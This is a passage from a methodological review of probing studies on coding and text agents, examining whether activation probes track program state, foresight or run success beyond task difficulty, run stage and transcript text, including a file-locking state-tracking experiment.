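When Silva and colleagues retrained the probes on shuffled labels, the AUROC fell to about 0.50. This result is almost guaranteed when the test tasks are separate from the training tasks, because shuffled labels follow no rule that could carry over to a new task, so even a very powerful probe would score about 0.50. In Hewitt and Liang's control, a powerful probe could do well by memorising words, because the same words appeared again in the test. Shuffling the labels can reveal mistakes such as test data leaking into training, but it can't show which of the many properties that correlate with the real labels the probe has picked up.

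A probe may be picking up test output that is already in the transcript. An agent often runs tests after an edit, which adds a line such as "12 passed". The agent may then write that the fix works, and the probe reads the activations at those words. The visible tests aren't the benchmark's tests, but their results will often agree. Learning from test output is a sensible way for an agent to track the program, so the representation wouldn't be false, but the activations would add nothing to what anyone could read in the transcript.

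A text baseline given the latest test output and the agent's own comments would measure how much of the probe's score that text explains. Another check is to score the probe only on tokens that come after an edit but before the agent next runs anything, when the transcript contains no result for the new version. The most demanding comparison would use programs that all pass the visible tests and measure whether the probe can identify the ones that fail the hidden tests.

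The probe may also detect only that editing has begun. Before the first edit, the program almost never passes the benchmark's tests. Suppose that half of the recorded tokens come before the first edit, and that the program passes its tests at half of the tokens after it. A detector that outputs 0 before the first edit and 1 afterwards looks at nothing in the code. Its AUROC follows from three steps:

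1. A quarter of all tokens are positive, and they all come after the first edit, so the detector gives them a 1.
2. Of the negative tokens, two thirds come before the first edit and get a 0. The other third come after it and get a 1.
3. A positive token therefore beats a negative one in two thirds of pairs and ties in the rest. The AUROC is 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/6, or about 0.83.

The proportions are invented, so the match with the best reported score is a coincidence. But a detector like this could clearly reach scores in the reported range. It would also transfer between benchmarks, because agents explore before they edit in all of them.

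By the same calculation, a gap of about 0.10 in AUROC, like the one between Qwen and Laguna, could arise simply because one model's edits succeed more often. The detector's AUROC is 0.88 if the program passes its tests at 70% of the tokens after the first edit, and 0.79 if it passes at 30%. Qwen's higher scores may therefore not be a sign that it encodes the program more strongly, which is how Silva and colleagues interpret them.

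The most direct control is to drop every token before the first edit. Comparing only tokens that follow the same number of edits would be stricter, since a program may be more likely to work after its third edit than after its first. If the probe still scores well, it must be detecting more than the stage of the run.

Slow changes over a run cause a related problem, which neuroscientists have studied in recordings of neurons. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted randomly and independently of the task. A standard analysis still classified 42% of them as representing the value of an action. The analysis treated every trial as independent, but the firing rates and the values both changed slowly, so they often rose or fell together by chance.

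In the coding study, testing on new tasks protects against drift that happens to match the labels in one run, but not against drift common to all runs, such as the transcript getting longer and the program tending to improve. To measure the effect of this shared drift, researchers could swap whole label sequences between runs, matching them edit by edit, then retrain and test the probe on the swapped labels. These labels would still start negative and turn positive at about the usual time, but they would no longer describe the program in that run. This control would probably score above 0.50, and only the real probe's lead over the control would be evidence that it reads the state of the particular program.

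### Predicting the program k steps ahead

For the second claim, Silva and colleagues used the same activations but gave each token written at step s the label in force at step s + k. They trained a separate probe for each k from 0 to 50, and left out the last 50 steps of each run so that every probe used the same tokens. Since runs lasted at most 100 steps, the remaining tokens all come from the first half of runs longer than 50 steps.

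For Laguna's probe for passing the tests, the scores at the best layer were roughly as follows.

| Steps ahead | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The scores drop steeply over the first 25 steps and then level off. Silva and colleagues call the reach of this signal the agent's "latent programming horizon" and put it at about 25 steps, where the curve flattens. On Pro, the score is still 0.60 at 50 steps, which is above chance. The curves had the same shape in a second analysis that looked no more than 15 steps ahead, which let the researchers keep at least 90% of the runs.

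The scores at distance 0 are higher than Laguna's 0.73 in the main results. Silva and colleagues attribute this to the different test set. That difference may be informative, because the first half of a long run probably contains more tokens from before the first edit. If 70% of the tokens come before that edit, the simple detector from the previous example scores 0.91 instead of 0.83.

Silva and colleagues describe these probes as predicting the outcome of future edits, but often there is no edit between the token and the step the probe predicts. The average run had 3.5 edits and the median run lasted 52 steps, so an agent changes the code about once in 15 steps, and some of those changes don't affect the label. The label five steps ahead is therefore usually the same as the present one.

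### Apparent foresight from a label that persists

Suppose two runs last 20 steps each. In the first, the agent fixes a bug in two edits.

| Steps | What the agent does | Program passes its tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | reads the code | no |
| 5 | makes an edit that fixes half of the bug | no |
| 6–8 | runs a test and reads more code | no |
| 9 | makes an edit that fixes the rest | yes |
| 10–20 | runs more tests and submits | yes |

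In the second run, the program never passes its tests. The predictor outputs 1 if the program passes now and 0 if it doesn't, with no information about the future. As in the study, only the early steps count, which here are steps 1 to 12 of each run.

The predictor gives a 1 to steps 9 to 12 of the first run and a 0 to every other step. When the question is whether the program will pass four steps later, the correct answer is "yes" for steps 5 to 12 of the first run, because the program passes from step 9 onwards. The predictor gives a 1 to four of those eight steps, and a 0 to the other four and to every step where the correct answer is "no". Half of the positive steps therefore score higher than every negative step and the other half tie with every negative step, so the AUROC is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.75.

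| Steps ahead | Steps with the answer "yes" | Of these, steps scored 1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 12 | 4 | 0.67 |

The score falls quickly at first, then more slowly, and stays above chance at every distance. The curves in the study have the same general shape, although nothing in this example predicts an edit.

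Jin and Rinard's Karel study included a persistence baseline, which took the robot's true current state and predicted that nothing would change. One step ahead, the baseline was right 83.9% of the time and their best probe 79.2%. Two steps ahead, the probe was right 77.3% of the time and the baseline 75.6%. The baseline was hard to beat because it started from the true current state, which the probe could recover only 82.3% of the time. But every step in Karel carries out an operation, and three of the five operations can move or turn the robot. A coding agent leaves its program unchanged at most steps, so persistence should be considerably harder to beat there.

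An easy first test for the coding study would score the probe trained on the present label, without retraining, against the labels 5, 10 or 25 steps later. If it did as well as the probes trained for those distances, the results would contain no evidence of foresight. A stricter test would use only tokens where the program currently fails and the agent will make at least one edit within the next k steps. Every token would then have the same present label, so detecting that label couldn't help the probe predict the later one. The probe would have to separate programs that will soon start passing from those that will keep failing.

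Even a probe that passes this test could be detecting an easy task rather than a plan, since the agent is more likely to eventually fix an easy bug. This may be why the scores level off above 0.50 instead of falling to chance, because a task is as easy at step 50 as at step 1. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) compared successful and failed runs of the same task from this dataset and found that early probes barely beat chance.

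The model might also remember the published fix. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact task description for some Verified tasks. OpenAI didn't test Laguna or Qwen, but the repositories are public and many developers train models on them. A model that recalls a fix has information about the program it will write, but that is different from working out the later edits while exploring the code. Repeating the study on private repositories would help distinguish the two.

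Silva and colleagues compare their result to the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found in the chess network Leela. Unlike that work, the coding study doesn't test whether the model's choices depend on what it represents. Silva and colleagues leave steering the agent along a probe's direction to future work, but they have published the runs, so other researchers can check the probes against test output, the stage of the run and persistent labels.

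## Separating task progress from task difficulty

Task difficulty is an even bigger problem for probes that predict whether a whole run will succeed than for probes of the current program, because an agent's chance of success depends heavily on the task. Several studies from 2026 report that activations predict success well, but few of them can show whether the probe detects how an attempt is going or only which task the agent is attempting.

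### Twenty runs of two tasks

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tasks from the Django web framework. One agent attempted each task ten times, failing once on django-10914 and nine times on django-10973. Their example predictor has no access to the runs and scores each one by its task's failure rate, which is 0.1 for django-10914 and 0.9 for django-10973.

The two tasks together have ten failed runs and ten successful ones, which makes 100 pairs of one failed and one successful run. The predictor ranks a pair correctly if it gives the failed run the higher score.

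| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-10973 | django-10914 | 9 × 9 = 81 | correct |
| django-10914 | django-10973 | 1 × 1 = 1 | wrong |
| django-10914 | django-10914 | 1 × 9 = 9 | tie |
| django-10973 | django-10973 | 9 × 1 = 9 | tie |

The *pooled AUROC*, computed over all the pairs with each tie counted as half, is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. The *within-task AUROC* uses only the 18 pairs in which both runs attempted the same task. These are all ties, so it is 0.50.

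The example slightly overstates the predictor's performance, because each failure rate includes the result of the run being scored. If the predictor used only the other nine runs of the task, its pooled AUROC would be 0.81, which is still high for a predictor with no information about the run.

The two scores are related by

A_pool = w·A_within + (1 − w)·A_cross

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task, and A_cross is the AUROC over the remaining pairs. In the example, w is 0.18 and A_cross is 81/82, or about 0.988, which gives 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

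The share of pairs that come from the same task, w, shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. With 250 tasks of each of these two kinds, there would be 5,000 runs and 6.25 million pairs, only 4,500 of them from the same task. The pooled AUROC would still be 0.90, but w would be 0.07%. For Laguna's 5,000 actual runs on SWE-bench Verified, w is about the same.

Information about individual runs can raise pooled AUROC even when w is small, because a probe that detected a coming failure would also rank cross-task pairs better. But the pooled score alone can't show whether that information or task difficulty produced it. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that with one attempt per task, w is zero, and difficulty alone could then account for any pooled score.

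Pooling runs from several models adds another complication, because some models fail more often than others. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, warn that AUROC mixes an agent's ability with the difficulty of the task, and can stay high even when the difficulty estimates are useless. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore compare runs only if the same model attempted the same task.

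Probes for progress have a similar weakness. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) studies robot-control models rather than text agents. It labels each step with the fraction of the run that remains, 1 − t/T, where t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. Suppose an easy task takes 10 steps and a hard one takes 40. At step 5, 50% of the easy run remains, compared with 87.5% of the hard one. A probe could predict both labels from the step number and the identity of the task, without detecting anything the robot has achieved.

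### Evidence that activations predict success

In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested three open coding models on 200 tasks in a Linux shell, 1,014 database questions and 971 short Python problems. Runs lasted at most ten turns. They trained a linear probe to predict success from the final layer's activations at the end of each action, averaged over the run. They left out the final "submit" command so that the probe couldn't rely on it.

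The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.650 to 0.842 across the nine combinations of model and environment. The stronger of two baselines used 48 features of the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens, and scored between 0.575 and 0.800. The probe beat this baseline in eight of the nine combinations, and its average lead over all nine was 0.06.

Every test task was new to the probe, but each model attempted each task only once, so it was impossible to compare a model's runs on the same task. There was also no baseline that used only the task. The probe may have outperformed token probabilities by detecting which tasks were hard, since activations contain much more information about the task. It also averaged over the whole run, so it could pick up error messages the agent had received. A probe on activations from before the first action would show how much of the score comes from the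 task alone.

Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, labelled individual steps instead of whole runs. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on expert runs in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. Their labels came from a three-stage procedure:

1. From a given step, let the agent continue to the end several times, and average the final rewards.
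2. Compare this average with those of steps already classed as successful or failing. It counts as typical of a group unless it falls in the group's most extreme 10%, meaning the lowest averages among successful steps or the highest among failing ones.
3. Label the step "successful" if its average is typical of successful steps but not of failing ones, and "failing" in the opposite case.

This use of *conformal prediction* limits each kind of labelling error to 10%, provided the new steps resemble the earlier ones. Steps typical of both groups or neither get no label.

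On ScienceWorld tasks like those in training, linear probes classified 83% to 100% of steps correctly, depending on the layer and the step. On new kinds of task, one probe scored 50% and the rest scored between 73% and 100%. In ALFWorld, scores ranged from 60% to 95%. Every ALFWorld score is a multiple of 5%, as it would be if each probe were tested on only 20 steps, so small differences between layers or steps mean little.

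The study included new tasks but didn't compare runs of the same task, and it had no difficulty baseline. Early in a run, the label is close to a measure of difficulty, because the average result of continuing from the start is the agent's average result on that task. In ScienceWorld, the agent's first reply is always "OK", so it has barely begun by step 2. Yet at step 2 the probes were 100% accurate at all four reported layers, on both sets of tasks. It seems more likely that this accuracy reflects which task the agent was given than how well it was doing.

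Kaur and colleagues also added a "success" direction to the activations at step 3 of ScienceWorld runs. Accuracy rose by 1.1%, compared with 6.8% for a standard method of further training. They call this result preliminary.

### Stopping runs that will probably fail

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used probes to save computation. Three small models each made 800 runs in TextCraft, where the agent crafts items from recipes, and another 800 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe predicted the risk of failure from the activations at the last token of the agent's action. If the predicted risk was above a threshold, the system would stop the run.

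The researchers chose the thresholds so that about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded passed all six checks. For the best model in each environment, these thresholds saved 60.2% of generated tokens in TextCraft and 54.9% in WebShop. In TextCraft, the probe for Qwen 2.5 7B already had an AUROC of 0.86 after one round.

A baseline that used only simple features of the agent's behaviour, such as token probabilities, output length and the number of earlier errors, did worse than the probe. For Qwen3 1.7B in WebShop, with a stricter target of keeping 95% of the successful runs, the baseline saved 9.9% of the tokens and the probe saved 41.6%. But the baseline's features don't include the task description, so it can't detect that an item has a complicated recipe. A model that reads text might do better. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models to predict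 failure from a coding agent's last three actions and their results. Without access to activations, these models reached an AUROC of 0.64 at the fifth step. The study had only one run per task and model, so task difficulty may explain part of this score too.

Ruan and colleagues kept all attempts at a task in the same split, so the test tasks were new to the probes. They had eight attempts per task in TextCraft and four in WebShop, enough to compare runs of the same task, but they report only pooled scores.

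Stopping runs based on task difficulty alone could save a lot of computation. Suppose a system stopped every run of django-10973 after one turn and let every run of django-10914 finish. It would keep nine of the ten successful runs, which meets the 90% target, and stop nine of the ten failures. However, it would have no information about any particular run, and the agent would never solve django-10973.

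One WebShop result is harder to attribute to difficulty. For Qwen3 1.7B, the AUROC rose from 0.591 after the first round to 0.896 after the third. The shopper's request is in the prompt from the start, so a probe that used only the request should have scored well after the first round. The later activations may contain information about whether the agent has found a suitable product. But search results also show how many products fit the request, which depends partly on the task. The later scores also exclude runs that had already ended.

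### The same probe scored both ways

Bulut tested the difficulty explanation on a reasoning model that had attempted 128 maths problems 256 times each. After four tokens of reasoning, a probe on the activations predicted success with a pooled AUROC of 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496, no better than chance.

A probe trained on runs pooled across problems may mainly detect difficulty and miss a weaker signal about the attempt. To check, Bulut subtracted each problem's average activations before training another probe. Its within-problem AUROC was still at chance after four tokens but reached 0.556 after 32. Separate probes for each problem found a strong signal in only three of the 22 problems. In two of those three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the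 model had answered without reasoning.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made the same comparison for coding agents, using the SWE-bench Verified runs published by Silva and colleagues. The within-task score can use only tasks with at least one success and one failure, which left 203 of the 500 tasks for Laguna and 174 for Qwen. Each task is weighted by its number of success-failure pairs, so with ten attempts, a task with five failures has a weight of 25 and a task with one failure has a weight of nine.

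The researchers replayed the runs up to the end of turn 1, 3, 5 or 10 and read the last token's activations at four layers. Linear probes then predicted each run's final outcome on tasks not in their training data. The mean within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. After correction for multiple tests, only one result differed reliably from chance, a Qwen result with an AUROC of 0.551.

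A length baseline used three inputs: the number of tokens so far, its logarithm and the number of turns. For Laguna, it had a higher pooled AUROC than the best activation probe at every turn tested.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of the length baseline in pooled AUROC | 0.071 | 0.093 | 0.055 | 0.029 |

At a given turn, every run has the same number of turns, so a length baseline can distinguish runs only by their amount of text. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) reports that runs on harder SWE-bench Verified tasks are longer and fail more often, which would help a length baseline. But within tasks, the length baseline scored only 0.502 to 0.503.

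Probes could recover the length of the text from the activations almost exactly and could identify the code repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00. The low within-task scores therefore don't mean that the activations were uninformative in general.

### How large a signal the test could miss

A score near 0.5 doesn't prove that there is no signal. For Laguna, the standard error of the within-task AUROC was 0.0193. To have an 80% chance of detecting a signal, the true score must be about 2.8 standard errors away from 0.5:

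2.8 × 0.0193 ≈ 0.054

The test would therefore probably have detected a true within-task AUROC of 0.554 or more, but it could easily have missed one of 0.53. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues say they can rule out values of about 0.554 or higher. This claim is slightly too strong, because a test with 80% power misses a signal of that size one time in five.

Two design choices may also have hidden a signal. The researchers trained the probes on pooled runs without subtracting each task's average, a step Bulut used. To save memory, they also excluded Laguna runs longer than 16,000 tokens, which left 142 of the 203 tasks. The median run in the full dataset, across both models and both benchmarks, had about 36,000 tokens, so the Laguna result may apply mainly to short runs. The Qwen analysis kept all 174 tasks and produced much the same result.

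### Why the signal grows later

Before the agent writes its first token, all ten attempts at a task have the same prompt and therefore the same activations. No probe can separate them, so the within-task AUROC is 0.5. After one turn, the attempts differ only in the first reply and its result. Success still depends on many later choices, which the model makes partly at random, so even a perfect probe might predict the outcome poorly.

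As a run continues, mistakes and discoveries accumulate. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed 63,657 coding runs of at least ten turns by three Llama 3 models. A predictor that used the text and simple features of the agent's behaviour had a within-task AUROC of 0.509 after one turn and 0.598 after ten. Because the same runs appear at both points, the rise can't come from short runs dropping out. For Laguna and Qwen, a predictor using similar features reached 0.656, but only with the complete run. The activation probes stopped at turn 10, so the study doesn't show whether activations would improve on the text at that stage.

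The signal was stronger for weaker models. After ten turns, the predictor scored 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one. For Qwen3-Coder 480B, a much stronger coding model, predictions stayed at chance through turn 20. Weaker models may fail in more visible ways, such as by repeating a search. *What Resolve Rate Hides* identifies search loops as the clearest sign of failure in coding runs, but warns that task difficulty may explain part of the link between loops and failure.

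A third dataset, with 17 models, showed the same tendency. The within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These scores are rough, because the dataset contains only about 1,000 same-task pairs, or roughly 60 per model.

Tests of early prediction also need a cutoff that can be identified during the run. Some studies test a predictor after the first 25% of a run, a point that can't be located until the run has ended. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt one published monitor, its AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% point and 0.566 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of text. The run's final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614, so much of the advantage at the 25% point probably came from information that a live monitor wouldn't have.

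The early signals were too weak for deciding when to stop a run. In simulations with recorded Laguna runs, stopping early increased the number of solved tasks only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the token budget. Difficulty was more useful for deciding which tasks to attempt. Ranking tasks by their token use and another model's success rate led to up to 3.5 times as many solved tasks as attempting them in turn.

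### The final outcome and the current program

Silva and colleagues labelled the program's current state at each step, whereas Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues labelled every step of a run with the run's final result. This difference matters when comparing two attempts at the same task.

| | Program after turn 10 | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | fails its tests | success |
| Second attempt | fails its tests | failure |

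A probe that decoded the current program perfectly would give both attempts the same score after turn 10, so it would predict their final results no better than chance. Such cases are probably common because most runs contain few edits. The low within-task scores therefore don't refute the claim that activations encode whether the current program works.

Differences in task difficulty make it harder to interpret the pooled AUROC of up to 0.83 as evidence that the probe tracks task progress. A program is likely to spend more steps in a working state if the task is easy, so difficulty can help predict the current state. Testing on new tasks prevents a probe from scoring well by memorising which tasks are easy, but the probe can still learn what easy tasks have in common.

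The reanalysis is more relevant to the claim that activations predict the program up to 25 steps ahead. Near the start of a run, the program 25 or 50 steps later is often close to the final one. If early activations barely predict which attempt at a task will succeed, they probably contain little information about that later program beyond the task's difficulty. But the look-ahead probes also used tokens from as late as step 50, where activations may contain more information about the individual run.

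The repeated attempts allow a more direct test. Researchers could compare two runs of the same task by the same model, at the same step and after the same number of edits, where one program passes its tests and the other fails. A probe could not use task difficulty or the stage of the run to tell the two apart. If it still usually ranked the passing program higher, it would be detecting something about the particular program, although that information might come from test output already in the transcript.

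## Comparing the probe with the transcript: a file-locking task

Test output in a transcript can make a probe appear to detect the state of the program. To measure what activations add, researchers need a baseline that gets the same text as the model. Ideally, the text in the task determines the state without stating it. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built such a task in *Computation, Not Memory*. Their linear probes recovered the state about as well as a classifier that counts words, and both did badly once the state had changed. They also asked the model about the state directly and tested whether its answers explain the agent's actions.

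### One lock, two toggles

The agent works in a small simulated file system with three log files and a report. Each file is in /logs or /archive, and is either locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to /archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It has at most eight turns, with one command per turn, and can use a turn to check whether a file is locked.

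The first observation lists every lock. After commands two, four and six in each episode, a background job picks one file at random and toggles its lock. The next observation names the file but doesn't give the lock's new value.

Suppose beta.log starts out locked, the first two toggles both affect it, and the agent never checks it.

| Time | New text about beta.log | True state | Last written value | Replay |
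|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | "beta.log: locked" | locked | locked | locked |
| After command 2 | lock toggled | unlocked | locked | locked, flipped once = unlocked |
| After command 4 | lock toggled | locked | locked | locked, flipped twice = locked |

The last written value is wrong after one toggle and right again after two. A replay flips that value once for each later announcement. If v is +1 for "locked" and −1 for "unlocked", and n is the number of toggles since someone last wrote the value, then

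state = v × (−1)ⁿ

This always gives the true state, so the transcript contains all the necessary information. But the state depends on the product of two factors, which a weighted sum of those factors can't compute. Linear probes for black and white discs in Othello failed for the same reason.

### Probes against three text baselines

Mouseli and Moayedi compared their probes with three predictors that use only the transcript. The *TF-IDF classifier* applies logistic regression to the transcript's word counts, with less weight on words that are common across transcripts, so it is a linear probe on word counts instead of activations. The *last-value rule* returns the value most recently written for the file. The third predictor is the exact replay.

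The probes read Qwen3-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model reasoned. The table gives *balanced accuracy* for 150 test episodes. This is the average of the accuracy on locked files and the accuracy on unlocked ones, so guessing gives 0.5.

| File | Probe | TF-IDF | Last-value rule | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha.log | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| beta.log | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
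| gamma.log | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| report.txt | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The probes' average lead over TF-IDF was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 3.7. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.49. If that had been the only control, the lead would have been 30 points, and researchers might have concluded that the activations reveal the state of the locks.

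All three imperfect methods score fairly well because most written values are still correct. In a related set of 400 prompts with four files each, the last written value was right in 74% of cases. The probes' accuracy was 0.92 to 0.96 just after a value appeared in the text and fell to 0.55 to 0.70 five turns later.

To distinguish these cases, Mouseli and Moayedi refitted the probes and scored them separately on current and outdated values. For Qwen3-8B, the average AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.94 on current values, depending on the layer, and between 0.54 and 0.61 on outdated ones. For Qwen3.5-9B, probes on early layers scored well below 0.5 on outdated values, which means they tended to predict the old value. Probes on later layers scored closer to chance.

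They also made pairs of transcripts that differ only in whether one file starts locked or unlocked. The background job then toggles the file once, so a good classifier should give a higher score for "locked" to the transcript where the file started unlocked. The TF-IDF classifier never did this, although it correctly ranked every comparison pair without a toggle. Changing one word shifts a linear classifier's score in essentially the same way whatever else the text contains, so a classifier that ranks every untoggled pair correctly will rank the toggled pairs in the wrong order.

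At layer 8 of Qwen3-8B, the probe behaved much like the word counter, ranking 11% of toggled pairs and 91% of untoggled pairs correctly. At layer 20, the figures were 51% and 85%. The probe could still read the locks that hadn't changed, so the toggle had made some difference by that layer. It seems to have weakened the old value without replacing it with the new one, at least in a form the probe could read. For Qwen3.5-9B, the probe ranked 65% of 65 toggled pairs correctly at its best layer.

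The choice of token may have limited the probes' performance. They had to find all four locks at a single token, before the model had reasoned or anyone had asked about a particular file. As in the RePlace experiments, the model might still be able to look up a fact that is missing at that token.

### How strong the text baseline has to be

A text baseline is only useful if it gets enough text and enough training examples. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.84 with 500 labelled examples and 0.90 with about 5,000. A probe will therefore look better against a baseline with little training data. For sentiment, activations had a clear advantage, at 0.97 against 0.83. Sentiment depends on how words combine, as in "not bad", which a classifier based on word counts handles poorly.

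The text given to the baseline matters just as much. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to intervene, reports that probes beat a TF-IDF baseline only modestly before the model reasons but substantially afterwards. However, the baseline uses only the original input, while the later activations also reflect the model's written reasoning. Showing that the activations contain information that the text doesn't would require giving the baseline that reasoning too.

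*Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used an even more limited text baseline. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received a record of controlled experiments, in which each action changed some variable after some delay, followed by a yes-or-no question about which variable an action affects directly or how long the effect takes. The TF-IDF baseline received only the question. The table gives balanced accuracy on new families of problems.

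| Predictor | Original mechanisms | After renaming | Changed delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, question only | 0.736 | 0.611 | 0.000 |
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.958 | 0.847 | 0.583 |
| Nonlinear probe, last layer | 0.944 | 0.875 | 0.250 |
| Model's own yes or no | 0.653 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| Rule that compares paired experiments | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The control shows how much can be predicted from the wording of the question alone. It scored 0.736, far above chance, without access to the evidence. On changed delays it got every answer wrong (0.000), presumably because a pattern in the training questions no longer held. The linear probe's higher score shows that the activations contain information from the record, but not that they are better than the transcript, because the control couldn't read the record. The paired-experiment rule could read it, and scored 1.000 in all three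 columns. Its weakness is that it also accepted 94.4% of cases in which a variable merely copied the one the action had changed.

### Asking the model instead of probing it

In the file-locking study, Mouseli and Moayedi also asked the model whether a given file was currently locked. They scored its answer by the log-probability of "locked" minus that of "unlocked". Unlike a probe, this method needs no training, and the question specifies which file to look up.

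The table gives the AUROC of these answers. A value is outdated if the background job has toggled the lock an odd number of times since the value last appeared.

| Model | Current value, no reasoning | Current value, after reasoning | Outdated value, no reasoning | Outdated value, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

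Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.87 overall, with 0.99 on cases where the written value was current and 0.28 on cases where it was outdated. If it had followed the written value as closely on outdated cases as on current ones, it would have scored about 0.01 on the outdated ones, so it sometimes allowed for the toggle but more often repeated the old value. Qwen3.5-9B didn't clearly favour either value, and reasoning didn't improve its answers.

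These failures don't involve long chains of updates. An episode has only three toggles spread over four files, so correcting an outdated value nearly always takes just one flip.

### How transformers combine state changes

A transformer can learn to combine far more updates than this within a single pass through its layers. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained Pythia and GPT-2 models to track three or five objects through sequences of up to 100 rearrangements. Applying one rearrangement per layer would require about 100 layers. The models instead learned to combine neighbouring rearrangements, then neighbouring pairs, then groups of four. This is an *associative scan*, and it works because the order of the updates matters but their grouping doesn't:

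a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄)

Each layer doubles the number of updates covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 (2⁷ = 128).

The same method works for a lock. Suppose eight events occur, and the first, third, fourth and seventh of them toggle beta.log. For that lock, the events are

flip, keep, flip, flip, keep, keep, flip, keep

1. Combining neighbours gives flip, keep, keep, flip, since two flips cancel out.
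2. Combining those gives flip, flip.
3. The last step gives keep, so the lock has its original value.

The same scheme also covers written values, which act as instructions to set the lock. "Set to locked" followed by "flip" is equivalent to "set to unlocked", and a new written value overrides everything before it.

Both probing and patching supported this account. With each additional layer, probes could recover the final arrangement for sequences about twice as long. Patching showed that increasingly long stretches at the start of a sequence became unnecessary at deeper layers, as expected if later tokens already carry the combined effect.

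Some of the models also used a shortcut based on parity, which is whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. They first computed the parity of the total, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then used a scan for the rest. Some attention heads in their early layers attended to the odd rearrangements. For a lock, parity is the complete answer, because only whether the number of toggles is even or odd matters.

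A basic limit of the architecture therefore probably doesn't explain why Qwen3-8B failed to apply one toggle. But Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models specifically on this problem, and they leave open whether models use the same mechanism for situations described in ordinary language.

Studies of ordinary language models suggest that they often don't update a stored record of the world when something changes. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave Gemma and Llama models texts in which, for example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S contains a sock, and someone swaps the contents. When asked about Box R, the models used the swap to redirect the lookup to Box S and retrieved "sock" from its original mention, rather than rewriting their record of both boxes at the swap. In one Gemma model, 38 of 672 attention heads were enough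 to answer 89% of the questions, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of the same size.

This agrees with the finding by Tang and colleagues that models gather the relevant information once the question is clear. They also found that when a text says someone removes an object from a box, the model marks the object as removed without tying the mark to that box. They predicted that an instruction to remove a hat from Box 0 would make the model treat a hat in Box 3 as removed too. CodeLlama 13B made this kind of mistake in 84% of cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 49%.

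If Qwen models also apply updates only on demand, a probe at the token before a command would often miss the lock's current state. But Qwen3-8B also tended to give the old value when asked directly, so the timing of the lookup can't be the whole problem. A toggle may be harder than a swap because the model can't copy the answer from another mention. The word "sock" is already in the text after a swap, but the lock's new value after a toggle may never have appeared for that file.

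### Reasoning just before the command

The models can reason before each command or give the command directly, so Mouseli and Moayedi could compare the two modes in the same model. They also varied what remained in the transcript from earlier turns. Every version kept all the observations and commands, so a replay was always possible. One version kept nothing else, another also kept the short notes that accompany the commands, and a third kept both the notes and the full reasoning.

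The table gives the violation rate, which is the percentage of attempts to move or delete a file in /logs where the file was locked. Qwen3-8B ran for 500 episodes per condition and Qwen3.5-9B ran for 300.

| Before each command | Kept from earlier turns | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Commands | 22.8 | 15.2 |
| Reasoning | Commands | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Reasoning | Commands and notes | 2.3 | 3.7 |
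| Reasoning | Commands, notes and reasoning | 1.4 | 3.4 |

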